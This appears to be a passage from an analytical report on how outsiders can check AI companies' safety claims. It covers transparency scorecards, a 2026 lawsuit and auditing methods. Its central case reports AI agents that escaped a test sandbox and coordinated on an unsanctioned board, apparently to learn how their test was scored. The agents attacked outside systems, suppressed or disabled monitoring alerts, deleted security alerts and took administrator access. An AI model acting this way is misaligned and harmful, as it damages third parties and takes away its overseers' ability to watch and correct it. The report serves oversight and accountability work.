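OpenAI also said that an automated monitor covered all standard internal deployments of its coding agents, read their full conversations and reasoning, and alerted staff to suspicious actions. This is more detail than most companies give, but the institute could not check these claims.

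### Scoring disclosure for its own sake

Researchers can avoid much of the problem with zeros by measuring only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company earns a point for publishing the information, so one that publishes nothing about its training data correctly gets a zero there, whatever the data was like.

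Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. They often published safety tests, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't show that a company behaves well. A developer could earn points for clearly describing a weak safety test, or lose them for keeping a thorough one private. Effort also affects the score. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six, out of 13, whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted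 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 and that Meta's fell from 60 to 31. But the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder, which explains part of the fall. Individual disclosures are safer to compare. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025.

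### One company, two scorecards

IBM came first of 13 in the transparency index but seventh of 16 in the White House study, with a score of 53%. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and the White House study's method came from the index. The difference is therefore more likely to come from what each scorecard counts than from how strict the scorers were.

| White House commitment | IBM | OpenAI |
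|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 86% | 71% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 67% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% (by default) | 100% |
| Research on societal risks | 50% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 50% | 100% |
| Red-teaming | 0% | 100% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 0% | 100% |
| Security of model weights | 0% | 67% |

In the White House study, IBM scored higher than OpenAI on one commitment, public reporting, the one closest to what the transparency index measures. IBM fell behind mostly on security and testing, where the indicators concern specific practices. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues put OpenAI in a middle group that averaged 36.

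Even there, some of IBM's zeros reflect gaps in what it published. IBM used both its own volunteers and an outside company for red-teaming, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the volunteers had covered the required risks, and too little information about how the outside company worked. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the White House study included evidence only through the end of 2024, and IBM's transparency score rose significantly in 2025.

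The transparency index is the better guide for choosing a supplier that explains how it built its model. Neither scorecard shows whether IBM kept its promise to test for dangerous abilities, so anyone who wants to know would have to ask IBM what its red-teaming covered.

### A list of contradictions

*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. It presents the pairs as inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises, but gives no scores. The entries on Anthropic and OpenAI include claims that both companies called for regulation while lobbying against particular rules.

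The group chose which contradictions to list and doesn't say how it found them, so readers can't tell what share of a company's checkable statements were contradicted. Four contradictions would be a terrible record out of five statements but a good one out of five thousand. Readers also can't compare companies by counting entries, since a longer list may only mean that the group searched harder or that the company's leaders talk more.

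Many of the pairs don't involve a promise. Sam Altman once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us" and later predicted that advanced AI would change the world less than people expect. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing the worst case the first time and the likely case the second. Similarly, a company can want testing to be compulsory and still object to how a particular bill would require it.

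One entry on Anthropic is closer to a commitment that someone could check. According to ControlAI, Anthropic said it would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that it "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The second statement is plainly about advancing the state of the art. Whether it contradicts the first depends on the first statement's exact wording, its date and whether Anthropic meant it as a promise. ControlAI gives only a paraphrase, so a checker would need to find the original statement before reaching a verdict.

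## What investigations, lawsuits and later admissions showed

Scorecards and lists of contradictions compare public statements with each other, so they miss anything a company has left out of all of them. Accidents, investigations and lawsuits sometimes bring out private facts later, and outsiders can then check how much the public record had revealed. The most important case so far is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

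### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a more capable model that it had not released. According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face got in touch.

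METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking, whereas Nolan had reported in July that they broke in to steal the answers. Outsiders could not have worked out either the numbers or the motive from OpenAI's policies and system cards.

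OpenAI had said in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey that an automated monitor covered all standard internal deployments of its coding agents, yet an attack went unnoticed for days. The answer may have been accurate, because a hacking test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards is arguably not a "standard" deployment, but it may still have given readers too much confidence.

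The public record did contain one clear warning, in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. Five months before the attack, a careful reader of the card could have known that OpenAI's models could tamper with alerts and that at least some of the company's monitoring was too slow to stop them.

That reader could not have known how OpenAI monitored its hacking tests, or how often agents had already escaped control. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

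### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes all the allegations in the complaint "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on any of them.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several assurances:

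- It had put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes (closed test environments) strong enough to stop them from getting out and doing real damage.
- It ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

This is the same kind of comparison that outside checkers make, but the complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances without quoting or dating them. The exact words matter because an escape can contradict "We test models in secure sandboxes", while "we design our sandboxes to be secure" could remain true after one. The dates matter because an assurance OpenAI gave in 2024 might have been accurate for the models and test environments it had then.

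Bonta contrasts these assurances with allegations that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

If OpenAI staff saw the signs and ignored them, any assurance the company gave in those weeks was false, and someone there had reason to know it. If staff missed the signs, it is possible that nobody lied, but it is hard to call the oversight constant. The second version is easier to prove, since OpenAI itself says it heard about the attack from the victim.

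Some of the evidence comes from after July. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's autumn disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These admissions support the state's argument that the danger continues, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI's statements before July were misleading when it made them.

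Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. The article is an AI-assisted summary, so it is better treated as a lead than as proof of what the state has pleaded. If the summary is right, California is making an argument similar to the Midas Project's in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, but unlike the Midas Project, the state has the power to demand documents.

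### The legal basis of each claim

The state relies on two bodies of law, according to a forum post by Vinyas (*Vinyas's Shortform*, 2026). California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code allows the Attorney General to sue over a public nuisance, roughly a harm to the community at large.

| Claim | Law | What the state alleges | Does it depend on what OpenAI said? |
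|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practices | Unfair Competition Law | False or misleading public statements about the safety of its models | Yes |
| Fraudulent practices | Unfair Competition Law | Agents used deception to get into other organisations' systems | No |
| Unfair practices | Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk | No |
| Public nuisance | Civil Code, and also the Unfair Competition Law | Breaches interfered with people's property, and unsafe testing puts anyone with a connected device at risk | No |

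Only the first claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements matched its conduct. California could win on nuisance, and get an order that changes how OpenAI tests models, without a court deciding whether the company's safety statements were true. It could also win on the first claim and lose on nuisance, since a statement can mislead people even if nobody suffers a break-in.

For the claim about statements, the Unfair Competition Law may suit the state better than SB 53 with its good-faith exception, because a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed. The penalties are much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A court would have to find this many violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million:

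1,000,000 / 2,500 = 400

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it calls unfair, which could cost far more than the penalties. Garrett Baker, who commented on Vinyas's post, thought the case would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before the trial.

### OpenAI's reply and the number of incidents

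OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack that included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

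The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also hacked three companies during tests. But it answers the claim of unfair practices better than the claim of deception. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight, what happened at Anthropic doesn't affect whether that was true. Pusateri's statement, as quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Boone and Barmann, 2026), does not address the earlier assurances.

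The most striking new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this figure, so it is probably not too high. But the public has it only from OpenAI's opponent in court, without a definition of "lost control" or the total number of tests. Eighty failures would be alarming in either a thousand tests or ten million, but for different reasons.

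The number can still be set against what OpenAI had published. Fortune reported that by 16 October the company had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Suppose that all 19 are among the 80, and that each published case covers one incident. The share that the public knew about in mid-October was then at most:

19 / 80 = 0.24

So an outsider who had read every disclosure would have known about fewer than a quarter of the incidents. The true share could be lower, because some of the 19 may not count as a loss of control, or higher if OpenAI grouped several incidents into one case.

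The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been with investigators. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, 47 days before it sued, and says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire. The state says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to.

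Vinyas argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the state, it is hard to believe that its public posts about transparency were made in good faith. That goes a little too far, because companies often contest the scope of a subpoena, and their lawyers can be cautious while other staff sincerely want to publish. The subpoena and the replies to it would show who is right, and a court may eventually see both.

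The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were also jointly demanding answers about the attack. Its summary says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had kept that model in-house, so the wording is loose at best and shows that an official document can get a basic fact about deployment wrong.

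Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they don't amount to eight separate investigations. According to Vinyas, most states other than California use the incidents mainly to argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users by concealing what happened. California instead treats the public and the owners of the attacked systems as the victims, and its case rests partly on its own investigation.

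### Did the models reach the Critical threshold?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, critics argued that the attack also showed that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework's clause on halting development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

As Nolan explains, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

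Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading would put the models at Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. He thought the best counterargument was that the flaws may not have been of every severity level, and that the threshold might require something more serious, such as control over the core of a computer's operating system.

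Johnston's doubt applies only to the first way of reaching the threshold, because the second does not mention severity. The critics have a stronger case on the second. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than a general goal to attack it would have given them. It remains unclear whether their strategy was new and whether Hugging Face counts as "well-defended". A popular platform with a security team might count, but the term may refer to targets such as banks or power grids.

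OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. It said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report. Based on what was public in July, the verdict is "not decidable", because outsiders lacked details of the flaws and of Hugging Face's defences. Even with those details, the verdict might have been "ambiguous", because "well-defended" is vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

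In August, OpenAI said that a different model, Astra, might reach Critical, and in September it announced that Astra was the first to do so. This implies that, in OpenAI's view, neither of the July models had reached the threshold. That indirectly answers Calvin's question, but it doesn't show how the company applied its definition to the attack.

A breach of the halting clause would also be harder to prove than some of the July criticism suggested. Calvin described safeguards that OpenAI must implement before development can continue, but the clause requires OpenAI only to have *specified* them, which it could do in a document that outsiders never see. To prove a breach, outsiders would need to know when that document was written and when the model became capable enough to trigger the clause.

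The legal consequences are unclear too. Nolan calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. If SB 53 covers only OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, the company could violate the Preparedness Framework's halting clause without breaking the law.

OpenAI did halt some work later in the year, but the public learned of it days afterwards. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September. OpenAI has since said the pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anyone checking OpenAI's public statements in those five days would have found no mention of the pause.

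### A case that ended in a settlement

California's case may take years, but an earlier US case about an AI product has already ended. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of deceiving customers about Evolv Express, a weapons scanner that many schools had bought. Evolv had advertised that the scanner used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The Commission alleged that it missed some weapons and raised alarms over ordinary school belongings. According to the Commission, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student with it.

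Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect, and allowed certain schools to cancel their contracts. The company said the inquiry concerned its past marketing, not the value of its system. That distinction is fair up to a point, because a scanner can be useful and still fall short of its advertisements. The settlement is also not a court finding on how well the scanner works.

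Outsiders could have known a good deal about Evolv before the Commission acted. The stabbing was public, and the BBC reported in 2023 that the scanners had missed knives in schools. Schools had no reason to protect the company's reputation, and they used the scanners every day, so they could see the false alarms.

Nobody outside OpenAI was in the position of those schools. OpenAI ran its tests on its own computers, and the public learned of one failure because it hit another company, which noticed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. No customer or outside victim could have reported that, because it would have happened entirely inside OpenAI.

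### What auditors with private access can add

An auditor could look at such failures directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) defines auditing as a third party rigorously checking a developer's safety and security claims, and its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

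This kind of access would settle many of the earlier cases judged "not decidable". An auditor could ask Anthropic when it decided that Mythos Preview was in scope, or ask xAI for its review of the "human emulators". Each question might take an afternoon to answer. An auditor would help much less with "ambiguous" verdicts, because internal records can't settle what "publicly deploy" ought to mean. The records might show what staff thought it meant at the time, which would expose an interpretation that the company invented afterwards.

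For a claim such as "we monitor our tests", an auditor can also take a sample. Suppose that a share *q* of a developer's test runs had no working monitor, and the auditor picks *n* runs at random and checks each one. The chance of finding at least one unmonitored run is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of runs had no monitor, a sample of 20 would include at least one unmonitored run about 33% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 87% of the time. This works only if the auditor chooses the runs, because even a large sample chosen by the company may include no unmonitored ones.

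METR has told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop. An auditor would therefore need to test whether a company's monitor catches bad behaviour, perhaps by planting some, as well as confirm that it was running. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had disabled their monitoring, which makes such tests more pressing.

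Legal power to demand records does not guarantee access to them. California says it received mostly public material in response to its subpoena. An auditor working inside the company by agreement might see more in a week, but the company can usually decide what the agreement covers and whether to renew it. Some states want to make outside checks compulsory. Vinyas notes that at least one of the other suits asks the court to stop OpenAI from evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified that guardrails are adequate.

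Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, the auditors can check whether a company does what it says, but they will have no agreed minimum for judging whether that is enough.

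## How reliable the evidence is and how developers can shape it

Until outside auditors report, the public has to judge AI developers mostly on material the developers wrote or approved. Some of that material is strong evidence and some is almost worthless, and a developer can make strong evidence almost worthless without lying.

### Weighing one testimonial

The likelihood ratio, applied earlier to an invented job ad, is the probability of the evidence if a suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Forensic scientists use it to compare the prosecution's explanation of the evidence with the defence's, as the University of Dundee's *Relative support for competing propositions* explains.

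Suppose an investigator suspects that Tarn, the invented developer, deployed its latest model to customers before publishing the risk discussion. The figures here are invented too. The investigator starts with a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Tarn's launch post then quotes a customer who has used the model "for weeks". If Tarn deployed early, the chance of such a testimonial is 0.6. If it didn't, the chance is 0.05, because the customer might have been evaluating the model for Tarn or might be thinking of an older one. Then:

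likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.05 = 12

new odds = 1/4 × 12 = 3, or a probability of 75%

Suppose Tarn's communications staff remove testimonials that would reveal early use, so the 0.6 falls to 0.1. The ratio is then only 2, the new odds are 1/2, and the probability is 33%.

These results may be easier to follow as counts. (*What is the best way to present LRs*, a review of research on explaining likelihood ratios, found that existing studies don't settle the question.) Of 1,000 imaginary launches, 200 involve early deployment and 800 don't:

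| What the launch post contains | Early deployment | No early deployment | Share with early deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimonial of weeks of use, no editing | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| No such testimonial, no editing | 80 | 760 | 10% |
| Testimonial of weeks of use, after editing | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| No such testimonial, after editing | 180 | 760 | 19% |

Editing weakens the evidence most when the investigator finds nothing. A launch post with no testimonial would lower the investigator's suspicion from 20% to 10% if developers didn't edit their posts, but it barely lowers it when they do. An investigator who doesn't know about the editing will therefore be too reassured by a clean launch post.

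The example assumes that Tarn removes the revealing testimonials and leaves the harmless ones. If its staff instead tried to cut every mention of time, the 0.6 and the 0.05 would fall in the same proportion and the ratio would still be 12. The rare testimonial that got through would be as convincing as before.

An investigator who can't tell whether Tarn edits its testimonials can average the two cases. If editing is as likely as not, the chance of a testimonial given early deployment is 0.35, the ratio is 7 and the probability is 64%.

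The 0.05 is the figure people are most likely to get wrong. In a paper on DNA evidence, Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) warn that a high ratio may not support the prosecution if the alternative isn't the exact opposite of the prosecution's claim. An expert might compare "the DNA is the defendant's" with "the DNA comes from someone unrelated to the defendant", which leaves out the defendant's brother. In Tarn's case, the opposite of "Tarn deployed early" includes launches where customers had the model only to evaluate it. It is easy to overlook these and assume that no customer had the model at all, which would make the testimonial almost impossible and the ratio enormous. If customers evaluated the model in one in ten of the innocent launches, and half of those launches produced a testimonial of weeks of use, that would account for the whole 0.05.

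The vast majority of experts in forensic inference favour likelihood ratios, according to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025). These experts often have data on how common a DNA profile is, but nobody has counted how often innocent launch posts mention weeks of use. If the true figure were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the testimonial would raise the suspicion to 50%, not 75%. Trying several figures and reporting the range is therefore better than presenting any one result as a measurement.

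### Why ten articles can count as one

When there are two pieces of evidence, the second has to be weighed in the light of the first:

combined ratio = ratio of the first × P(second if true, given the first) / P(second if false, given the first)

Suppose an engineer says something revealing on a podcast, and ten news sites write it up. Once the interview is public, the sites are about equally likely to cover it whether or not the engineer was right, so their articles add almost no evidence beyond the interview itself.

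Treating the ten articles as independent leads to absurd results. If the interview has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises a 20% suspicion to 43%. Giving each article its own ratio of 3 produces a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises the same suspicion to more than 99.9%.

A news article adds evidence if the reporter learned something new, as Fortune did when it got Anthropic to confirm that early customers were testing its model. Several testimonials in one launch post may be less independent than they look, because the same communications team probably asked for all of them and may have suggested the wording.

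### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and no one can verify it. "We take safety seriously" is a clear example. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the reader and wants a somewhat different outcome. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its approach, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

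For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Tarn knows the risk, and readers want to estimate it accurately. Tarn wants their estimate to be 0.1 below the truth, and dislikes overshooting and undershooting that target equally. If readers believed exact figures, Tarn would subtract 0.1 from each one. Readers would learn to add it back, Tarn would subtract more, and exact figures would become uninformative.

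Two coarse labels, "low" and "elevated", can survive. Let *x* be the boundary between them. Readers who see "low" will estimate x/2, the middle of the lower interval, and readers who see "elevated" will estimate (1 + x)/2. A developer whose model is exactly on the boundary must have no preference between the labels, so the estimate it wants, x − 0.1, must be halfway between those two:

x − 0.1 = (x/2 + (1 + x)/2) / 2, which gives x = 0.7

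Tarn will therefore call any risk up to 0.7 "low". Readers who understand this are not misled, because they take "low" to mean about 0.35, but they can't tell a risk of 0.1 from one of 0.6. If Tarn wanted readers' estimate to be 0.25 below the truth, *x* would reach 1, so Tarn would call every model "low" and readers would learn nothing from the label.

This gives one reason to expect system cards to use coarse phrases such as "very low", although honest uncertainty would produce them too. Sobel and Crawford also found that, under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* show that a sender who shares the reader's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are exactly opposed can convey nothing useful. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they want to sell their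 models but would also suffer from a catastrophe. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both of the views economists have tended to hold, that informal talk generally works and that it is never credible.

Much of what developers publish carries some risk for them if it is false. Other people could test xAI's reported dishonesty score of 71.9% by running the same benchmark. California's ban on false statements also makes it legally risky to lie about some aspects of compliance. A claim like "Our safeguards are robust" carries much less risk, because no test result would clearly contradict it.

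### Statements that hurt the speaker

People find a company easier to believe when it says something that hurts its own interests. On the same idea, American courts normally exclude hearsay but make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled on how far this exception goes. A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted receiving and transporting the drugs, but said they belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of a confession. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris had done that, and later admitted inventing part of his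 first account.

The statements in a system card also need to be judged one by one. xAI's bad honesty score is credible because it reflects poorly on xAI. The claim that the score raised no serious concerns helped xAI, and appearing next to the score doesn't make it more credible. OpenAI's admission in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its monitoring reviewed actions too late to prevent harm is credible for the same reason as xAI's score. But OpenAI's account of what it had always meant by the disputed safeguard rule needs support from another source.

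An admission is also weaker evidence if the speaker has already been caught. Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded all of Harris's statements, because the police had found him with the drugs and he was trying to play down his own role. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face only after the victim had contacted it. The announcement was still useful, but by then OpenAI had little to lose by admitting the attack, so the admission doesn't make the rest of its account more reliable.

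Most accidental disclosures aren't statements against interest, because the legal exception for such statements relies on the speaker recognizing that the statement could harm them. The partners who praised Claude Mythos Preview had no reason to think that mentioning early use could hurt anyone, so a date from a testimonial still needs a second source.

(An investigator preparing a case for court wouldn't usually need this exception. The evidence rules in Lewis & Clark Law School's class materials treat an opposing party's own statements separately, and those don't have to be damaging when the party makes them.)

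### What silence means

Under some conditions, a company's silence reveals as much as an admission would. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can disclose as little as he likes. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

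*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't falsify it. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is bad, so he withholds nothing that matters to them.

If AI companies were in this position, nobody would need to search podcasts and job ads for clues. The argument depends on several conditions that safety disclosures often fail to meet.

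A company's silence is stronger evidence of a bad result when readers know that the company has the information. Suppose half of all models would fail a certain test, and a developer that runs the test publishes a pass but hides a failure. Let *q* be the chance that it ran the test. Silence then points to failure with a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − *q*), the same formula as for a zero on a scorecard. If the developer certainly ran the test, silence means the model failed. If *q* is 0.9, the probability of failure is 91%, and if *q* is 0.1, it is 53%, barely above the initial 50%. xAI's failure to publish a result for its internal biology and chemistry set was worrying because its framework made deployment depend on that result, so xAI should have had one. Silence about early customers is much weaker evidence, because readers don't know whether there were any.

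Disclosure also has to have almost no downside for the developer, but disclosing security measures such as insider-threat programs does have one. The claim must also be specific enough to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. Similarly, a developer may prefer a vague claim such as "industry-leading safeguards" to either disclosing details or saying nothing.

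Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable items. If Tarn runs 40 tests and its readers have time for five, it will show them the best five. A careful reader can still infer that the other 35 are no better than the worst of the five, but only if they know Tarn ran 40 tests.

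Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. People who read system cards rarely get that feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

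### How developers can shape the record

In the testimonial example, a developer can lower the 0.6 by controlling what people say, or raise the 0.05 by encouraging so many loose claims that none of them means much. It can also make the promise itself so vague that no evidence would clearly show a breach. Ordinary marketing, legal caution and poor record-keeping can have the same effects, even if the developer doesn't intend them.

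| Method | Example | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use vague terms | OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Ask before launch what result would count as failure | The developer may not answer, or may train the model to pass the test it names |
| Call a release a preview | Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental | Go by who has access, whatever the label | The contracts that would show whether customers were only testing are private |
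| Reinterpret a rule at launch | OpenAI did this in the GPT-5.3-Codex card | Accept only readings that earlier published text supports | A loosely written policy supports many readings |
| Withdraw old texts | Anthropic withdrew three versions of its compliance framework | Save and hash each version when it appears | Nobody can save a text that has already gone |
| Vet what staff say | xAI told an engineer to delete a post that ranked an unreleased model | Look for customers, suppliers and victims | Customers may have signed confidentiality agreements |
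| Boast | An xAI engineer said AI agents worked perhaps eight times as fast as people | Ask for a date, a model version and a measurement | The speaker may not know, and the company may not reply |

Boasting gets less attention than the other methods, but it can weaken the evidence as much as editing does. Suppose Tarn encourages every customer to mention long use, even those who have had little, and the chance of such a testimonial after an innocent launch rises from 0.05 to 0.3. The ratio falls from 12 to 2, as it did when Tarn removed testimonials. In the 1,000 imaginary launches, 120 testimonials would come from real early deployments and 240 from innocent launches. An investigator who made an accusation each time would be wrong two times out of three, and people might then ignore the correct accusations.

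Developers can also improve how their safety work looks on paper, and some are hiring people to explain it. Clearer writing helps readers, but it doesn't improve the evidence underneath. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, suggests rating the two separately. The reviewer rates a document from 0 to 4 in eight categories, whose weights add up to 100, and calculates:

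score = sum of (weight × rating / 4)

Safeguards and the risk that remains after them form the most heavily weighted category, at 18. The reviewer then labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A well-organised document could score 90 and still be labelled low confidence because the test results are secret.

Samadi acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgement. The method also gives partial credit for redacted material if the developer explains what it removed and why, but little or none for material it doesn't report. That is sensible, but it lets a developer gain points by explaining well why it withheld a bad result. Public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, as Brundage and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and no rating of the public document can fix that.

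### How investigators get it wrong

Investigators also distort the record, usually by accident. They can easily quote the clause that supports an accusation and omit the one that qualifies it, as Zach Stein-Perlman did in his mostly sound criticism of xAI over its honesty limit.

Zhu checked every quoted field against the saved texts, 2,130 checks in all, but acknowledges that this shows only that the quotations are accurate. An accurate quotation can still be unrepresentative. Linking to the full document helps, but most readers won't open it.

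Investigators can also be selective about which cases they report. If 5% of innocent launches produce a suspicious testimonial, the chance of finding at least one among 40 innocent launches is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

If investigators check many launches and report only the one that didn't match the developer's safety claims, readers will think the mismatch is more significant than it is. Investigators should therefore report how many launches they checked. This works for a planned search, but people often come across a mismatch while reading the news, and then there is no meaningful number to report.

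Hindsight is harder to correct for. A reader of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card in February couldn't have known which test results would turn out to matter. The card reported that the model had deleted security alerts in one test, but also that it had failed every challenge in another test, which covered multi-stage attacks. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it seems obvious that the deletions should have worried OpenAI. One remedy is to have the documents read by someone who doesn't know what happened next, but such a person may be impossible to find for a famous incident.

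Another is to write down the rules for judging a case before looking at it. Even careful researchers have to revise such rules. Zhu froze the final coding rules only after a first pass through the material raised six questions that the original rules didn't settle.

Investigators increasingly use language models to read long documents, and the models make mistakes. Samadi corrected two errors in a "Deep Research dossier", a name that suggests an AI research tool produced it. The dossier dated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to 18 September 2025, but the framework itself gives 15 April. It also relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although version 3.1 was current. Such errors can reverse a verdict, because someone who believed the September date would judge OpenAI's July 2025 launch of ChatGPT Agent against the wrong policy.

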